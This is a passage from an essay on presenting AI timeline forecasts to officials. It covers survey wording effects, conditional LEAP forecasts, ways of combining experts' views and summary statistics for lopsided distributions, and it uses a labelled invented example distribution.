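The result weakens the case for naming an early year to get the public's attention. Among ordinary adults who read a paragraph, an early date did not increase support for any of the proposed policies, and naming a single year would still cause misreadings. Lifland thinks the date in *AI 2027* moved many readers in the right direction. He may be right about those readers, but they chose to spend an hour or so with a vivid story.

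This finding is limited because most of the policies concerned jobs, and someone might care little about a basic income but a great deal about AI-designed weapons. Menon and Zhang also compared one named year with another and gave nobody a probability, so it remains unclear whether a range would have worked better.

Zhang's earlier *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports a similar result. In three experiments, making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. The experiments predate ChatGPT, so the public's indifference is probably not just weariness with AI headlines.

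One explanation could be that many people already want governments to act, so they don't need a date to persuade them. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation, and found limited knowledge, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government intervention.

Many people don't expect advanced AI to arrive at all. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes in which only 28.4% believed AI would ever lead to machines that could do every type of job as well as humans. Most of those who did believe it thought it was more than 20 years away. With such an audience, a briefer who moves straight to whether the median forecast is 2030 or 2038 skips the question they disagree on, which is whether it will happen at all.

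The Swedish answers are also somewhat inconsistent. More people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could match humans at every job, though it is hard to see how the first could arrive without something close to the second. Fors Connolly and colleagues worded the two questions differently, and respondents presumably pictured different things. Answers about "AI" in general are therefore a poor guide to what an audience believes about one defined milestone.

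### Whether officials react as the public does

If officials and the public handle forecasts alike, the public's indifference to AI dates is some evidence of how ministers might respond to them. The evidence that the two groups are alike is mixed. Friedman and colleagues found that officials and members of the public responded to percentages in broadly similar ways. Friedman found officials about as overconfident as people who answered identical surveys on a crowdsourcing website. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, aid staff and researchers, but they studied only about 85 policymakers and could have missed one.

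The climate experiment is the exception. Bosetti and colleagues repeated it with more than a hundred business students who had spent months preparing to play negotiators in a simulated summit. The students began with beliefs much like the policymakers', but were less confident in them and moved more readily towards the models' forecast. Showing them every model's forecast made no difference. If the researchers had tested only students, they would have underestimated how firmly policymakers hold to their first answers and missed the one format that seemed to help.

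Officials probably have the same trouble with probability as everyone else, and probably differ from the public when they have a position to protect or a decision to make. The overconfidence results are therefore fairly safe to apply to an AI briefing, but the public's indifference to dates is less safe to apply. A member of the public has nothing in particular to do about a forecast that AGI may come in 2030, but the forecast affects the decisions of an official drafting a law that will take four years to come into force.

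Officials who are confident on other matters may also know less about AI, and some are aware of this. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Asked whether they would feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. These figures are three years old and cover county and town officials, not national ones.

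Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and ChatGPT came out during that time. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, and a before-and-after survey is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, the rise contrasts with the flat response to Menon and Zhang's dates, so seeing what a system can do may persuade officials more than hearing when a better one will arrive.

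There is little beyond anecdote on how officials react to an actual AI timeline. Marcus's account of Krishnan's anger over *AI 2027* suggests that at least one White House adviser had taken the date as firmer than an estimate of the most likely year. This is one person's reaction, reported by a critic of the scenario.

A proper test of Ord's claim about how people hear a single year would be inexpensive. Researchers could give one group of officials only the median year from Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast, 2030, and show another group the forecast's probability of AGI arriving by each of several dates. Both groups would then estimate how likely the forecaster thought AGI was to arrive before January 2029 and after January 2037. The correct answers are 28% and 24%. If Ord is right, the first group's estimates would both be far too low.

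## Settle the event, the conditions and whose forecast it is

An official can read a probability curve correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. The curve may describe a different event from the one the official has in mind, hold only if governments do nothing, or blend the views of people who flatly disagree. Better phrasing won't fix these problems, so a briefer has to check for them before choosing a number.

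### The event

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI shows how much forecasts can depend on a question's wording. Its organisers surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with thousands taking part in the last round. In one question, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, they estimated when people could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The median year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

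These are nearly the same milestone. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the date for occupations should if anything be earlier. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats the two questions as different wordings of one. Respondents also considered a series of specific occupations before the question about all of them, and only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems a good reason for a gap of 69 years.

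An official could accurately quote the survey's 2047 date for tasks to argue for urgent action, or its 2116 date for occupations to argue for waiting. People mostly quote the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The sample is small, but a minister's staff have probably come across 2047 more often than 2116.

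Both forecasts are outdated, because the respondents answered in 2023 and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. They belong in a current briefing only as a warning about wording.

The more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. It compares them with forecasts from the public and from "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, which included a question about AGI.

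The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This is much less demanding than the 2023 survey's definition, which included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people. AI that did a good lawyer's work at three times the price could count towards LEAP's AGI without putting any lawyers out of work.

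A footnote to the same results describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a different standard from the 90th percentile. Anyone quoting the forecast should say which definition they mean.

Another, less obvious problem is that the panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI existed, not when it would arrive. The institute can score this forecast by counting votes, but the vote may not match AGI's actual arrival, and the institute has confused votes with events before. In an earlier round, panelists estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute reported the average answer, 23%, as though it were connected to the chance of rapid progress itself.

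A blogger who writes as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. They expect the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens, and to declare it mistakenly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

or 36%, well above the 23% they actually believe. The institute corrected its wording after the criticism.

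For the AGI question, the vote is more likely to come late than early. Experts may argue for years over whether AGI has arrived, and the disputes over Huang's and Brockman's announcements suggest that they will. A minister preparing for what AI can do, whatever people call it, would then need to be ready before the date of the vote. Panelists could also declare AGI too soon.

### The condition

The institute summarised the AGI result as a "median forecast that it will occur by 2050". That date assumes the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, so the forecast does not give even odds by 2050. The panelists first gave the chance of that recognition, and the median expert said 80%. They then assumed it would happen and forecast when, with the median expert giving 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

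The dates are therefore a *conditional forecast*, which applies only if a certain condition is met. Multiplying each figure by the 80% chance that the condition is met gives the overall chance.

| By the year | Chance if the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | about 80% |

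The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. Leaving out the words "if it happens before 2100" makes the median look about seven years too early. The remaining 20% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all.

These overall figures are approximate because they combine group medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. For example, three experts might give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 60% chance of arriving by 2050. Multiplying the two medians (80% and 50%) gives 40%. But the experts' own overall chances are 30%, 16% and 57%, with a median of 30%. Someone who has the individual answers should multiply each expert's two chances first and then take the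 median.

The next two rounds contain no new AGI date, but one includes another two-step forecast that can be misread in the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. The overall chance of one by 2035 is therefore about 31%, so a headline giving "even odds of an AI disaster by 2035" would overstate the risk.

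Some conditions concern the pace of AI progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists made separate forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if progress was rapid. An official who put 5% into a budget plan would be assuming rapid progress, perhaps without realising it.

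*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) handles this well. The researchers collected "all-things-considered" forecasts of the US economy, then asked the same people how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were and what they would expect under each. The typical overall forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with around 4% when experts assumed rapid progress. With all three kinds of answer, a reader can see how much of the overall forecast depends on the speed of AI progress and how much on what fast AI would do to the economy.

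### When the audience controls the condition

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace an AI company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That condition matters more to ministers and legislators than to most readers, because they are among the few people who could bring about such a slowdown.

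Lifland and colleagues are describing what will probably happen if nobody acts, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If an official hears only "2027", the date sounds inevitable, which is an especially harmful misunderstanding for someone deciding whether to intervene. If governments did intervene and the milestone arrived in 2033, critics might call the forecast wrong even though its condition had not been met.

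Governments can try to slow AI development or restrict access to AI systems. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", which would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count because the models had already been released. This is not a forecast of a slowdown, since a single restriction might delay AI development very little.

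Removing the condition requires an estimate of how likely a slowdown is and what it would do:

overall chance = (chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of arrival despite it)

Suppose a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by some date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, its overall chance of arriving by that date is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%.

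Forecasters at the Swift Centre have supplied estimates for this kind of calculation. They gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, whether voluntary or imposed, would delay TED-AI (AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) by a year or more, as Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. When Oscar combined their answers with the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, the median dates moved seven to nine months later.

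That adjustment assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI is about to arrive or decades away, which Oscar doubts. If AI takes longer, governments have more time to understand it and pass laws. The Swift forecasters' answers are consistent with his doubt. Four of them gave a 25–30% chance that the US government would impose at least a month's delay, four gave 55–70%, and those in the lower group tended to expect AI sooner. If a slowdown is less likely when AI arrives soon, it would mostly push back dates that were already late and would have less effect on the chance of a very early arrival. The seven to nine months should therefore be little comfort to a minister worried about the next two years.

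Which version to present depends on what the audience can do. An official deciding whether to slow AI development needs the forecast that assumes no slowdown, because it describes the result of doing nothing, and ideally a second that assumes one. Giving a US president only the overall chance would be odd, because it includes a guess about what the president will do. An official in a small country who is planning retraining for office workers has little influence over the pace of AI development, and needs the overall chance.

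Putting forecasts side by side with their events and conditions often shows that they can't be compared directly.

| Forecast | Event | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, tasks | Machines can do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | Median 2047 |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Machines can do every occupation more cheaply than people | None stated | Median 2116 |
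| LEAP, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI can do most non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace an AI company's human researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |

LEAP's 2050 is close to the older survey's 2047 only by coincidence. LEAP's panelists made their forecasts three years later and for an easier milestone, and without the condition their median would be about 2057.

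### Whose doubt the curve shows

A group forecast of 50% by 2035 can mean that every expert thinks the chance is 50%, or that half the experts are sure AGI will arrive by then and half are sure it won't. In the first case, all the experts are unsure, and questioning them further is unlikely to help much. In the second, half of them are badly wrong, and an official could learn a lot by asking each side what evidence would change its mind.

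Experts in the 2023 survey disagreed widely about full automation. Adamczewski combined the questions about tasks and occupations, and found that the median expert gave it a 20% chance by 2048. But a quarter of the experts gave it less than 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On occupations alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so a combined figure in the middle would describe the opinion of very few experts.

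Earlier charts of the survey made the experts' disagreement easy to miss. They shaded a 95% confidence interval for the *average* curve, which was narrow because the survey had enough respondents to estimate the average precisely. A casual reader could easily take the narrow band to mean that the experts nearly agreed. Adamczewski points out that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart, and instead shades the middle half of the experts' answers.

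Anyone combining many curves into one must also choose a method. The survey's organisers averaged the experts' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. The two methods can give very different results. If five experts give AGI a 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% chance of arriving by 2035, the median is 5% and the average is about 32%. A minister who hears 5% may do nothing, although two of the five experts think AGI is more likely than not to arrive by then.

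In the survey, averaging gave a higher chance of arrival by early dates than the median did, and a lower chance by late ones, so the median curve was more concentrated and looked more certain. Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. For a briefing about preparation, the average seems the better default, because it still reflects the views of a large minority who expect early arrival. If the two methods give very different answers, that is a sign of deep disagreement, and the briefer should tell the official.

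Averaging almost ignores the differences between very small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and a sceptic says 1%, the average is 5.5%, and if the sceptic says 0.1% instead, it is still 5.05%. Another method, which multiplies the experts' odds together and takes a root, gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski couldn't apply it to the survey because many respondents had answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% can reduce the group's result to zero.

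Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how the organisers worded the questions. Half the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a given probability. The others gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. For the automation of all tasks, the first group's median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years, while the second group's was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Officials seeking a forecast from their own advisers could ask the question both ways and see whether the answers match.

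Adamczewski suggests wording that conveys both the experts' uncertainty and their disagreement. In the full version, the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103, and the wording also includes how widely the middle half of the experts differed on each date. A shorter version gives only the two dates and calls automation unlikely by the first and probable by the second. Neither gives a median year, because Adamczewski wants readers to see a spread and expects them to remember a single year if given one.

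The shortest version, that automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", is less successful because it gives no probabilities. An official could take 2048 as the earliest possible date, although the underlying curve gives a 20% chance of arrival before then. Adamczewski also admits that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification even in the full version, since nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

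The dates are outdated, but a briefer can reuse the form. For LEAP it might read: "In spring 2026, AI experts gave about a 20% chance that most of them would agree AGI existed by 2039, and about a 60% chance by 2065." The briefer should add a separate sentence on how much the experts disagreed. Whether two dates are enough, and which two to choose, depends on the decision the official faces.

A briefer should also say who the experts are. The usual approach is to contrast groups, such as economists and people who work at AI companies. Karger and colleagues found that on AI's economic effects, the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them. One economist's view may therefore be a poor guide to what economists think.

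Forecasters' track records differ, though. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. LEAP's short-term forecasts fit this pattern of experts underestimating progress. In spring, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. Before the round closed, a test had already put one Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

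This is a reason to suspect that LEAP's AGI dates are too late, but it doesn't prove it, because a forecaster can be too cautious about next year's coding tests and still be right that the last few human skills will take decades to automate. It does mean officials shouldn't discount company leaders' forecasts merely because those leaders have something to sell, or trust superforecasters on AI merely because they did well on geopolitics.

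### The case against a single curve

Some critics think any single curve implies too much precision. A forecaster may be unable to justify choosing a median of 2040 over 2050, but the published curve will have only one median.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) develops this objection for policymakers. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The paper is about the risk of an AI catastrophe, but its argument also applies to timelines. Lohn begins by asking what the odds are of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

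One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the chance of a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, which supports 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the chance could be as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the 1/6 *Belief*, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the 4/6 *Plausibility*, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the outcome from 1. The gap between the two measures ignorance, which here comes from the three hidden sides.

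A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In Lohn's scheme, an expert divides 100% between evidence for, evidence against and ignorance. The probability is the share for divided by the sum of the shares for and against. An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. The first has a well-founded view and the second is close to saying "I have no idea", but a minister would hear the same number from both.

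Lohn proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An official could ask both questions about advanced AI arriving by 2030. The answers might show that two experts who give very different odds agree about the evidence for early arrival and differ only over how much weight to give the unknowns.

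Putting numbers on the answers is harder. Lohn combines the views of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's 100% is ignorance, the combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities. Probabilities also have a practical advantage in timelines, because dates pass and people can eventually check whether a forecaster's 20% chances came true about one time in five.

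Officials also need odds to make decisions. Suppose a programme costs £100 million now and would save £1 billion if AGI arrives by 2030, and nothing otherwise. On a simple calculation, it is worth funding if the chance of arrival by then is above 10%. An adviser who reports a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 70% may be describing the evidence honestly, but hasn't said whether the chance is above 10%. The official must still decide whether to fund the programme. Either choice implies a judgement about the odds, and it is better to make that judgement with an expert's estimate.

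Lohn's idea probably works best in a briefing when it is put into words. After giving the odds of AGI by 2030, a briefer could add a sentence on the main evidence for early arrival, which is that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. A second sentence could give Ord's point about mathematics and coding as the main evidence against, and a third could say that nobody yet knows how well the same methods will work elsewhere. These sentences would help a minister tell a well-founded 25% from a guess and judge what news should change the estimate.

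## Choose the numbers that stand for the distribution

Few ministers will study a whole probability curve, so whoever prepares the briefing has to pick a few numbers from it. Depending on the choice, those numbers can keep most of the information a planner needs or lose nearly all of it. The differences are easiest to see in a single forecast where every value is known.

### An invented forecast

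The example distribution is invented. It is nobody's forecast and no evidence about AI, but it has the usual shape, with an early peak and a long right tail. The milestone is AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Counting from January 2027, the chance of arrival within t years is

0.9 × Φ(ln(t/6) / 1.2)

The 0.9 is the chance that AI ever reaches the milestone, so there is a 10% chance that it never does. The rest of the formula describes the timing if it does. Six years is the halfway point, so there is a 45% chance that AI reaches the milestone before January 2033 and the same chance that it does so later.

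The 1.2 sets the spread. The expression in brackets is the number of steps from six years to t, where each step multiplies or divides the time by about 3.3 (e to the power 1.2). Φ is a standard function from the bell curve that turns steps into probabilities, giving 16% at one step below six years, 50% at six years and 84% at one step above. Twenty years is one step above six, so the chance of arrival within 20 years is 0.9 × 84%, or 76%.

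Cancer statisticians build survival curves in the same way when a treatment cures some patients. The model in *On estimating the time to statistical cure* divides patients into a cured share, who never die of the disease, and the rest, who eventually do.

### Three ways to name one year

A briefer who wants a single date can choose the mode, the median or the mean. In the example distribution, the three span almost eleven years.

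| Summary | Years from January 2027 | Date | Chance of arrival by then | Chance of arrival within a year either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.4 | Mid-2028 | 10% | 19% |
| Median | 7.1 | Early 2034 | 50% | 8% |
| Mean, if AI arrives | 12.3 | Spring 2039 | 65% | 4% |

The *mode* is the peak of the curve, which for a curve of this type falls at 6 / e^(1.2²), or 1.4 years. That makes 2028 the most likely calendar year, but its chance is only 10%, compared with 9% for 2029. The mode draws attention to early arrival but leaves out the later years, which hold most of the probability.

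People can also mistake the peak of a probability curve for its mean. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment in which Ibrekk and Morgan asked people to find the mean on various charts. On probability curves, people tended to pick the mode, which is the peak, unless the chart marked the mean.

The *median* is the date at which the whole formula equals 50%. Φ must then be 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.556, a value it reaches 0.14 steps above the halfway point. The median is therefore 6 × e^(0.14 × 1.2) = 7.1 years. It is later than six years because the chance of no arrival counts as later than any date.

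Two forecasters can share a median but disagree about the chances of early arrival and of no arrival, and a minister who hears only "early 2034" from both would think they agreed. For example, a second forecaster might give a 40% chance of no arrival but expect AI sooner if it arrives at all, with a halfway point of 2.2 years and the same spread as the example distribution. This forecaster's median is also about seven years, but the chance of arrival within two years is 28% rather than 16%, and the chance of no arrival is four times as high.

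The *mean* is the average waiting time. If AI arrives, the mean wait is 6 × e^(1.2²/2), or 12.3 years, about double the halfway point, because a few very long waits raise the average. There is a 73% chance that AI, if it arrives, will do so before this date. Including the 10% chance that AI never arrives makes the mean infinite.

In surveys, very late answers can pull the mean far above the median. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, respondents chose the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, with options running to the year 5000. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Adamczewski lists a median of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years until the automation of every occupation becomes 50% likely. These are averages across people, but very late dates distort an average across one person's possible dates in the same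 way.

The last column of the table shows the probability that advanced AI arrives within a year either side of the named year. If Ord is right that people hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", this is roughly the chance that the forecast they hear comes true. For the median, it is 8%. The margin would have to be more than five years each way to raise that chance to 50%.

Choosing a better year doesn't solve the problem. The most probable two-year window in the example distribution, centred on autumn 2028, holds only 19% of the probability. Even if arrival were certain, the 1.2 in the formula would have to shrink to about 0.11 for a two-year window around a seven-year median to hold 80%, and a forecaster would need to be extraordinarily well informed to justify that.

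### Why "plus or minus" fails

Adding a margin of error works for quantities that are about as likely to be too high as too low, but AI timelines aren't like that. The example distribution has a standard deviation of 22 years, assuming advanced AI arrives, so "twelve years, plus or minus 22" would put the early end of the range in 2017.

A briefer could easily write "seven years, plus or minus six", which looks cautious and covers January 2028 to January 2040. The chance of arrival before that range is 6%, and the chance of arrival after it, or never, is 33%, but a listener would reasonably assume from "plus or minus" that the two chances are about equal.

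For a lopsided forecast, a range made by multiplying and dividing works much better than one made by adding and subtracting. For example, "six years, multiplied or divided by 3.3" gives a range from 1.8 to 20 years. If advanced AI arrives at all, there is a 16% chance that it comes before this range and a 16% chance that it comes after.

Some cancer doctors already do something similar. In *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Nahm, Stockler and colleagues, 2022), 33 oncologists estimated the median survival time of people like each of their patients. A web tool then multiplied each estimate by a quarter, a half, two and three. For a median of 12 months, the patient heard a worst case of under 3 months, a most likely range of 6 to 24 months, and a best case of 36 months or more.

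The estimates were good medians, since 54% of patients lived longer than estimated and 46% lived less long. But they were poor predictions for individual patients, with only 27% falling within a third of the time the patient actually lived. The ranges were much more reliable. About half the patients (51%) lived for between half and double their estimate, as the researchers had expected, while 7% died within a quarter of the estimated time and 13% lived at least three times as long as estimated.

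Of the patients who answered, 91% found the three scenarios helpful. The trial had no comparison group, but in the researchers' earlier survey of 505 people with experience of cancer, 88% preferred three scenarios and 5% preferred the median alone. These results are evidence of what people like to hear, but they don't show that people understood the three scenarios better.

Briefers can use the oncologists' method but should not use their multipliers. In the example distribution, there is only a 39% chance that AI arrives between half the median time and double it, and a 23% chance that it takes more than three times the median or never arrives. Oncologists know the course of a disease from thousands of earlier patients, whereas forecasters have no earlier arrival of AGI to learn from.

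### What people imagine inside a range

The usual range in AI forecasting is the 80% interval, which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, but the example distribution has no 90th percentile. At its 10th percentile, Φ is 0.1 / 0.9. This point is 1.22 steps below the halfway point, at 1.4 years. The 80th percentile is the same number of steps above the halfway point, at 26 years. A 90th percentile would require Φ to equal 1, but Φ only approaches 1, so the chance of arrival approaches 90% without reaching it.

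A forecaster can avoid this problem by assuming that advanced AI arrives. The 80% interval then runs from 1.3 to 28 years, or from spring 2028 to the end of 2054. Those dates are accurate, but listeners still have to guess how likely arrival is in each of the years between them.

In the three studies reported in *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) gave people ranges for various quantities and asked which values in each range were more likely. According to EFSA, people split fairly evenly between those who thought all the values were equally likely and those who thought the central ones were more likely. Between 8% and 12%, depending on the topic, thought the extremes were the most likely. People who were better with numbers were more likely to imagine something like a bell curve.

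Both of the common readings go wrong on an AI timeline. Suppose two officials hear "80% likely to be between 2028 and 2054, if it happens". One spreads the 80% evenly over the range, and the other imagines a bell curve centred on 2041. Each would infer the following chance of arrival by January 2032, assuming that AI arrives at all:

| How the official reads the range | Chance of arrival by January 2032 |
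|---|---|
| Every year equally likely | 21% |
| Bell curve around the middle | 18% |
| The actual example distribution | 44% |

Both officials have heard a correct range that includes 2028, yet both underestimate the near-term risk by more than half. This is the strongest reason not to rely on an interval alone.

Dieckmann and colleagues found that placing a best estimate inside the range made people more likely to picture a bell curve. That would be useful for a quantity that follows one, but for an AI timeline it could replace one wrong shape with another. *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* suggests that readers of temperature forecasts also assume something close to a bell curve by default.

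Readers may imagine a lopsided distribution that suits their own views. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes a later experiment in which Dieckmann's team gave people a range for global warming. People who accepted climate change tended to see a bell curve or to think the higher values more likely, while those who were less accepting tended to think all the values equally likely or the lower ones more likely. Explaining the correct reading reduced the effect. An official who hopes to avoid AI regulation might similarly take "2028 to 2054" to mean "probably the 2040s", and a colleague who had only the range would have no grounds to object.

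A narrower range might help. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Rinne and Mazzocco (2013) gave 194 psychology students ranges for a town's annual rainfall, such as a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of the average. Each student saw ranges with a 60%, 75%, 90% and 95% chance, all consistent with the same bell curve, and quickly estimated the chances for other ranges. A flat shape best fitted the answers of 94 students when they were given the 95% range, but only 32 when they were given the 60% range. The wide ranges also led students to underestimate how much probability was near the centre.

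For the example distribution, the middle 50% runs from about the end of 2029 to early 2046. This range can be given even with a 10% chance of no arrival, and people may read it more accurately than a wider one. But it starts when there is already a 25% chance that AI has arrived, which is too late for someone preparing for the early dates. The experiment also used rainfall, which is roughly symmetrical, so it can't show whether narrower ranges help people picture a long right tail.

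### What people can recover from examples

People handle lopsided distributions well in some circumstances. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) had 619 adults watch 100 numbers between 1 and 10 flash past in a minute. The numbers came from one of six distributions, including one that rose quickly to a peak and tailed off to the right, as AI timelines do. Participants then predicted what another 100 draws would look like.

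One group built a distribution by placing 100 virtual balls in columns. Other groups answered direct questions, such as what the average would be or what value the 90th ball would have if all 100 were in order. Percentiles calculated from the first group's columns had a typical error of 0.94, compared with 2.09 for percentiles that people stated directly.

Ranges showed the same pattern. An 80% range taken from the drawings contained about 82% of the true values on average, while the ranges people stated directly contained between 48% and 65%. Goldstein and Rothschild think people probably had a fairly accurate picture in mind and lost accuracy when they turned it into statistics. If so, a listener given only a median or an interval has to reverse the step that people find hard.

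This result is encouraging, but the study didn't test forecasts. Participants had just seen the individual outcomes, on a short scale where "never" was impossible. Still, the result suggests describing an AI timeline as a count of outcomes. Of 100 futures drawn from the example distribution, AI arrives before 2029 in 16, from 2029 to 2031 in 24, from 2032 to 2036 in 20, from 2037 to 2046 in 16, after 2046 in 14, and never in 10.

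### Chances by fixed dates

Adding up those counts gives the cumulative probability at each date, which is the most useful short form of a timeline.

| Time from January 2027 | Date | Chance that AI has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | January 2029 | 16% |
| 5 years | January 2032 | 40% |
| 10 years | January 2037 | 60% |
| 20 years | January 2047 | 76% |
| Ever | – | 90% |

A good summary should show the early risk and the late tail, account for the chance of no arrival, and let people score the forecast later. The median shows neither the early risk nor the late tail, and it folds the chance of no arrival into its date without showing it. An interval gives early and late dates but doesn't show how probability is spread between them. Adamczewski's two-point wording does better because it gives each date its own probability. For the example distribution, it would give a 20% chance by mid-2029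 and an 80% chance by 2053. This wording also fails if the chance of no arrival is above 20%, because no date then has an 80% chance.

The upper end of an interval is also unstable when there is some chance that AI never arrives. If the forecaster puts that chance at 10%, the 90th percentile doesn't exist. If the chance drops to 9% and nothing else changes, the 90th percentile is about 2120, and at 5% it is 2068. The chance of arrival within 20 years changes much less, from 76% to 77% and then 80%. Fixed dates work better here because a small change of opinion about whether AI will ever arrive should make only a small difference to the summary.

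Cancer researchers had a similar problem with medians. Johnson, Greiner and colleagues (2015), in *Which Metrics Are Appropriate to Describe the Value of New Cancer Therapies?*, cite a trial of the drug ipilimumab. Median survival was 10.1 months with the drug and 6.4 months in the comparison group, a seemingly modest difference. But among patients who had joined at least three years before the cut-off, 25% of those on the drug had survived for three years or more, against 10% of the others. These groups had only about 50 patients each, but the medians would not have shown this difference even in larger groups.

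Johnson and colleagues suggest reporting survival rates at fixed times and the share of patients cured. For advanced AI, these correspond to the chance that it arrives by fixed dates and the chance that it never arrives. They also suggest reporting the mean, which can work for survival because everyone dies eventually, but can't work for an event that may never happen.

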